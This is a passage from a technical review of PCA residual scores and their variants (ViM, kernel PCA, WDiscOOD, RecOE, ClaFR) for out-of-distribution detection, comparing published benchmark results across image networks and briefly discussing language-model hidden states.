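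The other main network was ViT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. With ViT's features, iNaturalist became the easiest of the four sets for the residual score, at 98.57%, and Texture fell to 92.21%. Wang and colleagues suggest that Texture became harder because ViT responds strongly to local patches, and a texture image can contain familiar patches without showing a whole object. A designer therefore can't assume that anomalies the score detects with one network will also be detected with another.

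### Results on six networks

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more networks. The table gives the average AUROC over the four novel sets. The energy score combines all the class scores into one number, and an input counts as novel when the class scores are low. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

| Network | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Softmax | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis |
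|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | yes | 89.40 | 94.90 | 92.93 | 96.02 |
| Swin | yes | 87.57 | 87.77 | 92.88 | 92.16 |
| ResNet-50d | no | 77.99 | 71.08 | 87.01 | 88.33 |
| RepVGG | no | 78.10 | 76.38 | 84.19 | 86.07 |
| DeiT | no | 79.48 | 72.80 | 84.15 | 85.03 |
| BiT | no | 77.25 | 78.48 | 84.14 | 86.62 |

The residual score beats softmax on all six networks and energy on five. On ViT, energy beats the residual score on all four sets. The Mahalanobis distance beats the residual score on every network except Swin.

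The residual leads softmax by 3.5 to 9.0 points, depending on the network, but by 1.0 to 4.5 points when ImageNet-O is left out. The lead also depends on the measure. On DeiT, the residual has the higher AUROC, but at the 95% threshold it misses 74% of novel images, compared with 66% for softmax. It does better than softmax on DeiT only at thresholds that produce more false alarms than most operators would tolerate.

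Part of the Mahalanobis distance's lead may come from dividing by the eigenvalues, which gives low-variance directions more weight than the plain residual score does. In a study with tumour images as the nominal data, *MaRS* found that the ratio of novel to nominal residual energy was 1.64 times larger in the residual's low-variance directions than in its high-variance ones.

Once the features were available, computing the residual score for the 17,632 images of OpenImage-O took 1.7 seconds on a standard processor, compared with 2,135 seconds for the Mahalanobis distance. Most of this gap probably comes from the implementation. Rescaling the features once, so that every direction has the same variance, would turn the thousand class distances per image into ordinary Euclidean distances, which are quick to compute.

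### Nominal objects in the novel test sets

All these figures depend on the images treated as novel actually being novel. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as novel only if no object from any of the 1,000 classes appeared anywhere in it, even in the background.

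| Test set | Images that contain an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Texture, as Wang and colleagues used it | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from the labels. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". Others are accidental, such as a photograph of a zebra in Texture's "striped" category. Of the four sets that Wang and colleagues used, the two on which the residual score beat softmax on BiT are also the two most contaminated.

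If the contaminated fifth of the Texture images, which contain familiar objects, had residual scores like those of ordinary nominal images, the AUROC could not exceed 90%, even with perfect detection of the rest. It reached 97.66%, so most of the contaminated images must have had unusually high scores too. At the 95% threshold, the monitor accepted only 11% of the whole set, so it flagged at least 44% of the images containing a familiar object, although its intended false-alarm rate was 5%.

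Cleaning the set would hardly change the result, since the AUROC on the remaining images must lie between 97.1% and 100%. But the score evidently responds to the unusual look of these pictures as well as to unfamiliar objects. Whether that is an error depends on the monitor's purpose. A close-up of zebra stripes is unlike most ImageNet photographs of zebras, and an operator may want to know about it even if the classifier labels it correctly.

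For other detectors, contamination usually makes the results look worse. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Places, the share of novel images that detectors on a ViT missed fell by 19.6 points for softmax and 26.3 points for the Mahalanobis distance. A detector that correctly accepts a familiar object in the background is marked wrong on the contaminated set, so the comparison can penalise the better method.

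Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, from 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes. They tested ViM and the Mahalanobis distance on it but not the residual score alone. Performance varied widely between classes. The best combination overall, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it classified as bagels. A detector's average over a whole test set can therefore be a poor guide to its performance on the particular kind of novelty it will meet in use.

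### Blank images

They also tried synthetic images that any detector should catch, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a failed or covered camera might produce. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image as nominal, while softmax accepted none. Across 26 networks, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance each failed several synthetic tests on at least 21.

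ViM uses the class scores as well as the residual, so these failures don't show how the residual would perform on its own. But a long enough residual would have raised ViM's score above the threshold, so the residuals of these images were too short. A plausible explanation is that a blank image activates few features, so its feature vector is short. When the origin is near zero, a short vector has a short residual whatever its direction. Anyone who plans to use the residual score on camera images can check this in a few minutes by running the network on a black frame.

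### Which layer to monitor

Two years before ViM, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) tested the residual score under the name feature reconstruction error. It applied the score to several layers of each network, so the results show how much the choice of layer matters.

The experiments used three convolutional networks trained on small images: a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-20 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each network was then given images from two other sets as novel inputs. These sets include LSUN, which contains pictures of scenes. The table gives AUROCs in percent. Layers are numbered backward from the output, starting at 0.

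| Nominal data | Novel data | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.7 | 48.5 | 77.2 | | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 95.3 | 65.2 | 95.3 | | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 76.8 | 79.3 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 92.8 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 84.7 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 94.2 | 85.2 | | 93.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 96.0 | 94.5 | 90.1 | | 92.5 |

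At layer 0, the layer nearest the output, the residual score beats softmax in all six comparisons, by 1.3 to 8.1 points. It also beats the Mahalanobis distance every time, unlike in most of the ImageNet tests. A designer who had chosen this layer in advance would have done reasonably well, but would have lost 16 points on SVHN with the CIFAR-100 network. With the CIFAR-10 network, moving one layer inwards drops the score from 96.7% to slightly worse than chance.

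The dimensions of the CIFAR-10 network suggest a reason for that collapse. At layer 0, 29 directions account for 99.5% of the variance of 512 features, so the residual covers 94% of the feature space. At layer 1, the same share of variance takes 239 of 256 directions, which leaves only 17 in which the test can detect anything. A deviation in a random direction would have less than 7% of its energy there. Layer 2 also has a small residual space, 49 of 512 directions, yet its AUROC on LSUN is 95.3%, so a small residual space makes the test fragile but doesn't always make it fail.

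Ndiour and colleagues describe the 99.5% figures as an illustration. For the detector itself, they chose how much variance to keep by testing different values on Tiny ImageNet, a separate set of novel images. Tiny ImageNet was not among the final test sets, but it gave them information that the designer of a novelty monitor often lacks. They found that a non-linear version of the subspace raised the worst result from 48.5% to 92.4%. The features at that layer did separate the two sets, but the linear residual did not capture the separation.

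### The 2025 comparison

Tests of one score on a few networks can't show when to prefer it. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared the residual with 21 other scores on four nominal datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They mainly used a convolutional network (VGG-13), trained with three methods, and a pretrained ViT that they fine-tuned. They grouped the novel datasets as near, middle or far by their distance from the nominal images in the features of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions.

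They ranked the scores by AUGRC, the share of all test inputs that are novel but accepted, averaged over every possible threshold. Lower is better. For a fixed set of test inputs, AUGRC gives the same ranking as AUROC. They then used a statistical test to find which scores they could not distinguish from the best one for each combination of network and novelty group.

On the fine-tuned ViTs, the residual was one of the strongest scores. It was the best of 21 scores in 18% of comparisons, second only to a non-linear reconstruction error at 22%. An even split would give each score about 5%. The residual did best on far novelty, where the leading group contained only the residual and ViM when CIFAR-100 was the nominal data.

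On VGG-13 the residual rarely reached the leading group. For near novelty, the best detectors were mostly those computed from the class scores, such as energy. For far novelty, they were detectors that compare the features with class means, decision boundaries or nearby training examples. The training method could change this ranking even when the architecture stayed the same. Deep Gamblers, one of the three training methods, lets the network abstain for a penalty. With it, the residual and the Mahalanobis distance entered the leading group on some far datasets.

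In one worked example on a ResNet-18, the residual had an AUGRC of 213.94 thousandths, second worst of the 22 scores. Softmax had 180.18, and the best of the 22 had 175.89. A difference in AUGRC equals the difference in AUROC multiplied by the product of the nominal and novel shares of the test inputs, which can't exceed one quarter, so the residual's AUROC was at least 13 points below that of softmax. Ndiour and colleagues had found the residual ahead of softmax on a network of the same type, so the architecture alone does not determine the result.

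### Neural collapse and the ranking

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the ranking to the degree of neural collapse in each network. One of their measures is the mismatch between the class means and the last-layer weights, which is zero under complete collapse. It averaged 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13, depending on the dataset, and 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViTs, so the residual did well where collapse was weak.

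A natural explanation is that a strongly collapsed network has discarded most of the information that its classes don't require, and with it the differences that would have put a novel input outside the subspace. A network with weaker collapse still responds to other properties of the image. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give only correlational evidence, because they did not vary collapse while holding everything else fixed. Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70, but the ViTs differed from VGG-13 in both architecture and pretraining. They cite an experiment by Harun and colleagues that did control collapse during training and found that stronger collapse helps novelty detection. That finding does not by itself show whether the residual performs better or worse relative to other scores.

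The collapse measurements also do not yet allow a designer to choose a score for any given network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model on the measurements from VGG-13 networks to recommend a shortlist of scores. It worked well on ResNet-18. On the fine-tuned ViTs it did worse than a random shortlist of the same length, partly because the residual score seldom performed best on the training networks, so the model recommended it for only 18% of the ViTs.

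The leading scores changed again in a further test on 47 networks trained for ImageNet-1K. A version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales every feature vector to the same length was best in 34% of comparisons, and a score based on neural collapse was best in 17%. The novel data included NINCO, Places and SSB-Hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found many familiar objects in the last two.

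### Pretraining

The results on the six networks of 2022 can be used to roughly separate the effects of architecture and pretraining. ViT, Swin and DeiT are all transformers, but only the first two were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The residual score averages about 93% on those two and 84% on DeiT, the same as on the convolutional networks BiT and RepVGG. Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than architecture, though six networks are a small sample and they differ in other ways.

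Pretraining on ImageNet-21K also makes it less clear which test images are novel. ImageNet-21K contains many kinds of plants and animals that ImageNet-1K lacks, so some test images may show things that the network learned to recognise before fine-tuning. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining helped more on the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and found no substantial difference.

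In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) examined pretraining with 296 ViTs, most of which differed only in their training data and settings. They tested the Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use the same features as the plain residual, but not the plain residual itself. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, the best networks missed fewer than 30% of NINCO images under the Mahalanobis distance, while the best detector that used only the class scores missed 45% to 60%. The ranking reversed with CLIP pretraining followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. The feature-based detectors commonly missed more than 90%, and ViM was no better than the detectors that used only the class scores.

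Changing the learning rate could have a similar effect. Most ImageNet-21K networks fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.01 detected nearly all the synthetic images under the Mahalanobis distance. Those fine-tuned at 0.03 always missed at least 30%, and often many more, even though some were among the most accurate classifiers in the study. Accuracy on nominal data therefore doesn't indicate whether a feature-based monitor will work. A monitor may also need retesting after routine fine-tuning, even if the classifier appears to have improved.

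The residual score can still work well in some systems built on CLIP, despite these poor results. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left CLIP's weights unchanged and trained only a final linear layer, and the residual was among the best scores for far novelty on two of the four nominal datasets. The contrast could be due to the many near-novel images in NINCO or to Müller and Hein's fine-tuning of the whole network.

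### Language models

The experiments so far all use image networks. For language models, the natural input to a residual test is the hidden state, which is the list of numbers that a layer produces for each token (a word or part of a word). The evidence for language models is indirect and concerns only whether these states lie near a small subspace.

*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) applied PCA to the hidden states of six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, as they processed prompts containing worked examples of a task. The 30 leading directions accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance in roughly 5,000 dimensions. A residual test with M = 30 would therefore leave 10% to 60% of the nominal variance in the residual. At 60%, ordinary variation could easily mask a modest anomaly.

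These percentages may not hold for a monitor. The study pooled the hidden states of all layers, so part of the variance comes from differences between layers, while a monitor would usually examine one layer at a time. The study also scaled every hidden state to length one, which removes any novelty that appears only as a change in length. Its prompts were built around a few set tasks and probably vary less than the requests a deployed model receives, so a monitor for general use might need far more than 30 directions.

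Sample size is harder to judge for text than for images. By the M/N rule, data with 30 strong directions in 5,000 dimensions and a flat tail require about 3,000 independent samples to keep leakage from shifting the mean residual by more than half a standard deviation. A few long documents would supply that many tokens, but tokens from the same document are far from independent. A fair test would set the threshold on whole held-out conversations and use requests of a new kind as the novel data. Even if the nominal states were low-dimensional, the test would fail if the model represented new requests with the same directions as familiar ones, as BiT largely did with the iNaturalist plants.

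## Experiments with modified residual scores

The plain residual misses the iNaturalist plants that BiT maps into the principal subspace. Researchers have modified the score to address this and several other weaknesses. Their reported AUROC gains range from a fraction of a point to more than 30 points, mainly because the plain residual fails completely on some networks and does well on others.

### Adding the class scores

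The residual ignores which class an input resembles. Wang and colleagues designed ViM to restore that information:

1. Compute the residual length √r(x) from the network's features.
2. Multiply it by a constant α, chosen so that its average over the training images equals their average largest class score.
3. Treat α√r(x) as the score of one extra class, "novel", and compute that class's softmax probability.

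With class scores l₁, l₂ and so on, the probability is

ViM(x) = e^(α√r(x)) / (e^(α√r(x)) + Σ e^(l_i)).

Taking 1/ViM(x) − 1 leaves the ratio of Σ e^(l_i) to e^(α√r(x)), and minus the logarithm of that ratio is

α√r(x) − log Σ e^(l_i).

This expression increases with ViM(x), so both rank inputs in the same order. The first term is the scaled residual, and the second is the energy score. When one class score is much larger than the others, the logarithm is close to that score.

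Suppose nominal inputs have an average residual length of 5 and an average largest class score of 20, so that α is 4. A typical nominal input then scores about 0. A novel plant with the same residual length but a largest class score of 12 scores about 8, although the plain residual could not distinguish it from a nominal input. A texture with a largest class score of 20 and a residual length of 7 also scores 8.

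On BiT, ViM averaged an AUROC of 90.91% over the four novel sets, compared with 84.14% for the residual and 78.48% for energy. It beat both of these components on every set. At the threshold that accepts 95% of nominal images, ViM missed 41% of novel images, while the residual missed 56% and energy 80%. ViM was still weak on the plants, where its AUROC of 89.30% was below that of KL matching, which uses only the class probabilities.

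ViM had the highest average AUROC on all six networks that Wang and colleagues tested. Its lead over the plain residual was largest on BiT, at 6.8 points, and smallest on DeiT, at 1.1. On ViT and DeiT, ViM beat the Mahalanobis distance by only 0.2 points.

ViM, which adds the residual to the energy score, did worse than energy alone on two networks that Guan, Liu and colleagues tested in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their novel sets were iNaturalist, Places, Textures and SUN, a collection of scenes. On ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, ViM averaged 85.83% and energy alone 86.17%. On MobileNet, a smaller network designed for phones, ViM averaged 77.15% and energy alone 84.91%. The constant α gives the residual about as much weight as the class scores, whether or not the residual separates novel inputs from nominal ones.

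### Short feature vectors

Guan and colleagues explain why the residual can fail on such networks. They write its length as

√r(x) = ‖x − μ‖ sin θ,

where θ is the angle between the centred feature vector and the principal subspace. On ResNet-50, novel images had larger angles, as the theory predicts, but their features also lay closer to the nominal mean. The two effects partly cancelled.

For example, a nominal input 20 units from the mean at an angle of 30 degrees has a residual length of 10. A novel input 14 units away at 45 degrees has a residual length of 9.9, so it counts as slightly more normal.

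To check the distances, Guan and colleagues estimated the mean squared distance from the nominal mean. It was at least 393 for nominal images and at most 334 to 388 for the four novel sets, even after they raised the novel sets' variance estimates by 45% to allow for skewed features. They do not explain why a network responds more weakly to unfamiliar images.

To correct this, they divide the residual length by the length of the original feature vector, ‖x‖. If the two lengths in the example were measured from a mean near zero, the ratios would be 0.50 for the nominal input and 0.71 for the novel one. The division may also help detect blank images. If nearly all of an image's features are zero, ‖x‖ is tiny, but the residual usually isn't, because it is measured from the nominal mean, so the ratio is large.

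Even this regularised error, q, separated the two kinds of image only weakly, so Guan and colleagues multiply another score by 1 − q. With energy, the result is

(1 − q) log Σ e^(l_i),

where a low value indicates novelty. Unlike ViM, this needs no constant to balance its two parts.

On ResNet-50, the combination raised the average AUROC of energy from 86.17% to 88.81%. Most of the gain came from Textures, which rose by 6.6 points, while the other sets rose by 1.1 to 1.7 points. Combining it with ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy, gave the best result. The average AUROC rose from 92.95% to 95.78%, and the share of novel images missed at the 95% threshold fell from 31% to 19%.

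The improvement was less consistent on small images. Guan and colleagues combined the error with each of four scores and tested two networks on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100. The AUROC rose in 15 of the 16 cases, but in three of those the detector missed slightly more novel images at the 95% threshold.

### Curved nominal data

Nominal features may also follow a curved surface. A flat subspace large enough to contain that surface also contains many points off it, and novel inputs at those points have zero residual. Kernel PCA maps the features through a non-linear function and then applies ordinary PCA, so a flat subspace after the mapping can correspond to a curved region in the original feature space.

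Fang, Tao and colleagues tested two mappings in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The simpler one, CoP, scales each feature vector to length one. The other, CoRP, does the same and then applies random Fourier features. For each new feature it draws a vector ω_i from a Gaussian distribution and a shift u_i between 0 and 2π, then computes cos(ω_i·z + u_i), where z is the scaled feature vector. After a constant rescaling, the inner product of two mapped vectors is approximately

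exp(−κ‖z₁ − z₂‖²).

This Gaussian kernel is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant κ sets how quickly it falls with distance. In the mapped space, an input far from all nominal samples is nearly perpendicular to them, so it tends to have a large residual.

The following results are for ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1K as the nominal data, averaged over the same four novel sets.

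| Mapping before PCA | AUROC | Novel images missed at the 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 84.4% |
| Gaussian only | 50.6 | 94.9% |
| Scaling to length one (CoP) | 83.9 | 58.4% |
| Scaling, then polynomial | 78.0 | 68.0% |
| Scaling, then Laplacian | 80.6 | 62.5% |
| Scaling, then Gaussian (CoRP) | 87.5 | 48.6% |

Fang and colleagues attribute the failure of plain PCA to features that no flat subspace can separate. But scaling alone accounts for 26.4 of the 30.1 points gained, which suggests that the main problem was the length of the feature vectors. On SUN and Places, plain PCA had an AUROC of only about 45%, so novel images tended to have shorter residuals than nominal ones, as the explanation by Guan and colleagues predicts.

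The Gaussian mapping fails without scaling, probably because the squared distances between the original features are in the hundreds. Unless κ is very small, the mapped vectors are then nearly all perpendicular, and PCA finds no structure. Scaling limits every squared distance to at most 4, but it also removes any novelty that appears only as a change in length.

The gain from adding the Gaussian step after scaling depends on the network. The step raised the AUROC from 92.2% to 92.9% on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart. On a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 91.2% to 95.0%. Fang and colleagues combined CoRP with ReAct on ImageNet-1K and reached 95.98%, only 0.2 points above the simpler regularised error.

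CoRP took 0.086 milliseconds per image and 29 mebibytes of storage, compared with about 16 milliseconds and 20 gibibytes for a search through all the training features. Standard kernel PCA would need a matrix with a row and a column for each of ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million training images, which would take up about 6.6 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

Tuning is a bigger difficulty. If κ is too large, PCA becomes meaningless, and if it is too small, the score approaches the plain residual. Fang and colleagues chose their kernels and settings by hand and show the effect of κ on novel test sets, which a monitor's designer may not have. A 2025 follow-up to *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* explores kernels learned from data and replaces the random features with another approximation.

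CoRP also expanded 2,048 features to 4,096, which doubles the dimension ratio. If the number of strong directions is fixed and the tail is flat, leakage would then shift the residual by about 1.4 times as many standard deviations.

### Directions of unequal spread

The plain residual sums squared deviations without accounting for how much each direction normally varies. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* criticises existing subspace methods, including ViM, for overlooking this imbalance. Whitening, one possible correction, rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance.

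Chen, Lin and colleagues, in *WDiscOOD*, combine whitening with linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding the directions that best separate known classes:

1. Compute how the nominal features vary around their own class means, and rescale them so that this within-class variation is equal in every direction.
2. Find the directions in which the class means differ most relative to the variation within classes. Keep 1,000 of them for ResNet-50 and 500 for ViT.
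3. Measure the distance from a new input to the nearest class mean within the kept directions.
4. Measure its distance to the overall mean in the remaining directions.
5. Add the two distances, giving the second a weight of 5 for ResNet-50 and 1 for ViT.

Step 4 is a residual test like the one based on PCA, but it discards the directions in which the classes differ most instead of those in which nominal data vary most.

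On ResNet-50, the full score is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. The means of 1,000 classes differ along at most 999 directions, so the 1,000 kept directions can contain all the differences. Every class then has the same mean in the remaining directions. After whitening, the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class is therefore the squared distance to the class mean in the kept directions plus the squared distance to the overall mean in the remaining ones. WDiscOOD adds the unsquared distances and gives the residual distance more weight.

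WDiscOOD's results are correspondingly close to those of the Mahalanobis distance. Over six novel sets, it averaged 87.23% on ResNet-50 and 94.44% on ViT, compared with 86.64% and 94.27%. Its lead was larger at the 95% threshold on ResNet-50, where it missed 49.9% of novel images and the Mahalanobis distance missed 53.2%.

The residual part alone reached 86.56% on ResNet-50 and 93.72% on ViT, compared with 84.01% and 92.44% for the principal-subspace residual. This comparison changes both the scaling and the subspace, so it does not show how much each contributed to the gain. A separate test of the full score suggests that scaling matters a great deal on ResNet-50, where removing whitening lowered the average from 87.23% to 81.17%. On ViT, the average fell by only 0.9 points.

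A simpler correction keeps the principal subspace and applies the Mahalanobis distance to the residual. *MaRS* tests this on tumour images and reports better detection than with the ordinary residual length.

Both approaches are less suitable when nominal samples are scarce, because they divide by estimated variances. WDiscOOD adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to stabilise the discriminant analysis, much as shrinkage does. Because it does this only after whitening, it cannot correct directions that the whitening has already weighted too heavily. The whitening also removes directions with an estimated variance of zero, so the monitor cannot detect deviations along them.

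### Learning the subspace from example outliers

PCA finds the subspace that best reconstructs nominal data, but it does not optimize that subspace to separate nominal data from novel inputs. Outlier exposure trains the network with example outliers. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) use such examples to learn two subspaces, one for nominal features and one for outliers.

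Their method, RecOE, scales each feature vector to length one and centres it separately for each subspace. It then trains the network and both subspaces together, with the usual classification loss and three additional goals:

- each subspace should reconstruct its own data well
- each should reconstruct the other's data badly
- the two subspaces should share as few directions as possible

The detection score is the reconstruction error under the outlier subspace minus the error under the nominal one. A low value indicates novelty.

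For ImageNet-1K, Shen and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 and trained for four passes over the data, using images from ImageNet-21K as outliers. RecOE averaged an AUROC of 91.06%, compared with 81.58% for ordinary outlier exposure. It also beat the best methods that leave the network unchanged, but results varied widely between the novel sets. The table shows the share of novel images missed at the 95% threshold.

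| Novel images | Plain residual | CoRP | Mahalanobis, features scaled to length one | RecOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 95.4% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 7.9% |
| SUN | 98.0% | 62.5% | 66.2% | 30.7% |
| Places | 98.0% | 72.6% | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Textures | 46.1% | 9.1% | 5.7% | 55.1% |
| Average | 84.4% | 48.6% | 49.5% | 36.3% |

RecOE missed almost ten times as many Textures images as the scaled Mahalanobis distance, and more than the plain residual. Its largest gain was on iNaturalist. ImageNet-21K contains many plants and animals, which probably resemble iNaturalist images more than the close-ups of patterns in Textures. The other outlier-exposure methods in the comparison also missed at least 56% of Textures images, so the weakness is not specific to RecOE.

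Shen and colleagues also group their results by similarity to the nominal data. In the far-novelty group, RecOE missed 31.5% of images, only slightly more than the 27.9% missed by the scaled Mahalanobis distance. But these figures are averages over iNaturalist and Textures, and RecOE caught nearly all the images in one of these datasets while missing more than half in the other.

Judging from the score's definition, the monitor can detect some kinds of novelty that the outlier examples do not cover, but not others. If such an input lies outside both subspaces, both reconstruction errors are large and their difference is near zero. A nominal input has a clearly positive difference, so the monitor can still detect the novel input, though with a smaller margin than for a familiar outlier. If the novel input lies inside the nominal subspace, it looks nominal. Training moves the example outliers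 out of that subspace, but not necessarily other novel inputs.

The gain did extend to textures in a smaller experiment. With CIFAR-10 as the nominal data and Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, RecOE missed 11% of Textures images, compared with 16% for the scaled Mahalanobis distance. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so Tiny ImageNet may contain a wider range of images that are novel relative to it.

In another test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as nominal data and 800 others as outliers. At the 95% threshold, RecOE missed 63.6% of novel images, compared with 69.2% for ordinary outlier exposure, but its AUROC was five points lower, at 80.78%. They conclude that RecOE's effectiveness does not depend solely on a diverse set of outliers. The test supports this only weakly because of the lower AUROC, and they acknowledge having no guarantee for unseen kinds of novelty.

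Much of RecOE's advantage over the plain residual can be achieved without outliers. On the same ImageNet-1K benchmark, plain PCA had an AUROC of 57.44%, and scaling the features to unit length raised it to 83.86%. Learning the two subspaces while leaving the network unchanged gave 88.18%, close to the 87.53% from CoRP, which uses no outliers. Retraining the network added the remaining 2.9 points, but it took almost ten times as long per pass and would require an operator to revalidate the deployed classifier.

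### A subspace without nominal data

An operator may have a trained classifier but no access to its training data, for example because the data contain private medical images. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take the subspace from the classifier instead. Its last layer has one weight vector per class, and their method, ClaFR, uses the span of these vectors:

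1. Arrange the weights in a matrix with one column per class and apply a singular value decomposition.
2. Keep the leading directions until their singular values add up to about 90% of the total.
3. Project the new input's feature vector onto these directions and use the length of the projection as the score. A short projection indicates novelty.

For a feature vector of length one, the squared projection and the squared residual add up to one, so both rank inputs identically. The method is then a version of NuSA that drops the weakest weight directions.

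Without scaling, the projection and residual scores are no longer equivalent. A vector of length 2 with a projection of 1.6 has a residual of 1.2, while a vector of length 1 with a projection of 0.8 has a residual of 0.6. The longer vector has the larger projection, which marks it as more normal, but also the larger residual, which marks it as less normal. The published ClaFR algorithm scales the features but then appears to project the unscaled ones. If the experiments did the same, part of ClaFR's performance may come from novel images having shorter feature vectors.

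On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, ClaFR averaged 89.2% over five novel sets, compared with 86.8% for the next best method. Its lead was 0.8 points on MobileNet and 0.3 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ClaFR took 0.012 milliseconds per image.

ClaFR does not estimate a covariance, so its subspace has no sampling error and the M/N rule does not apply. The subspace is the same with 20 nominal samples as with a million, but setting the threshold still requires held-out nominal data.

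The drawback is that ClaFR no longer uses the correlations in nominal data. In the three-dimensional example from the start, suppose a classifier uses only the second and third numbers, so that its weights span those two directions. Measured from the mean, the novel input (0, 2, −2) lies in that span and has zero residual, even though its second and third numbers deviate in opposite directions and in nominal data they vary together. The nominal input (1.4, 1.6, 2.2) has a residual energy of 1.96, because ordinary variation in the first number now counts as novelty. More nominal data would not correct either error.

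ClaFR should therefore work best after strong neural collapse, when nominal features lie close to the span of the class weights. Its performance also depends on the number of classes. A two-class network has at most two weight directions, which leaves nearly all its nominal variation in the residual. ViT has 1,000 classes and only 768 feature dimensions, so its weights can span the whole feature space. Any residual then comes from the directions dropped in step 2.

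### Comparing gains across papers

Three of these papers tested the same older scores on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1K as the nominal data, but their networks had different weights. The table averages the AUROCs over the four novel sets they share: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

| Score | Regularised-error tests | WDiscOOD tests | ClaFR tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82.0 | 78.7 | 86.9 |
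| Energy | 86.2 | 49.6 | 88.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5 | 88.2 | 59.1 |
| ViM | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

Energy is among the best scores on two of the networks and no better than chance on the third. The Mahalanobis distance shows the opposite pattern, though differences in how the papers implemented it may contribute. ViM's performance varies by less than a point across the three networks. Combining features and logits, as ViM does, seems to protect against the failure of either one, even where it does not give the best result. But ViM did poorly on MobileNet in both papers that tested it there.

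The plain residual's scores differ just as much between tests. It averaged 57% in the kernel PCA tests and 84% in the WDiscOOD tests, although the second average includes two more out-of-distribution datasets. A modification that gains 30 points in the kernel PCA tests could not gain as much in the WDiscOOD tests, where the plain residual is already within 16 points of 100%.

The most consistent finding is that class information and the residual detect different kinds of novelty. In ViM's tests on BiT, the residual was strong on textures and weak on plants. Chen, Lin and colleagues also found that the residual part of their score did better on Textures, while the class part did better on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. The regularised error likewise improved the energy score most on Textures.

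Scaling the residual score by feature length also helped in several papers, mainly on convolutional networks where novel inputs produced short feature vectors. A designer can check in advance whether blank or corrupted images produce short vectors, but can't check this for every kind of novel input the network might receive once deployed.

The gains from kernels, discriminant directions and outlier examples depend more on the benchmark, and a test set with a single theme can exaggerate them. On BiT, Wang and colleagues found that the best of nine methods beat the average by 10.5 points on Texture and 14.4 on ImageNet-O, but by only about 6 on OpenImage-O and iNaturalist. Changing the mix of test sets can change which method scores best. If Textures were the only novel set, RecOE would rank far behind the scaled Mahalanobis distance instead of well ahead of it.

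## Experiments that vary the number of nominal samples

Wang and colleagues fitted their ImageNet subspaces to 200,000 images, far more than most operators have. Few experiments have varied only the number of nominal samples, N. Those that did so for the residual score on network features found only small losses, but they either used many thousands of images or drew tens of thousands of samples from each image.

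### The residual score on network features

Ndiour and colleagues refitted their detectors on smaller and smaller fractions of the CIFAR-100 training set, down to 20%, or 10,000 of its 50,000 images. The AUROC fell by less than one point in most cases and by more than five in a few. By the M/N rule, a subspace of 100 strong directions fitted on 10,000 images would shift the mean residual by only about 1%. The larger drops may belong to a different score in the same plots, which fits a separate covariance to each class and had only 100 images per class at 20%.

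Seleznova and colleagues found that GradPCA performed about as well with 10% of ImageNet's training images as with all of them. That is still roughly 128 images per class, and GradPCA needs them only to estimate one mean gradient per class.

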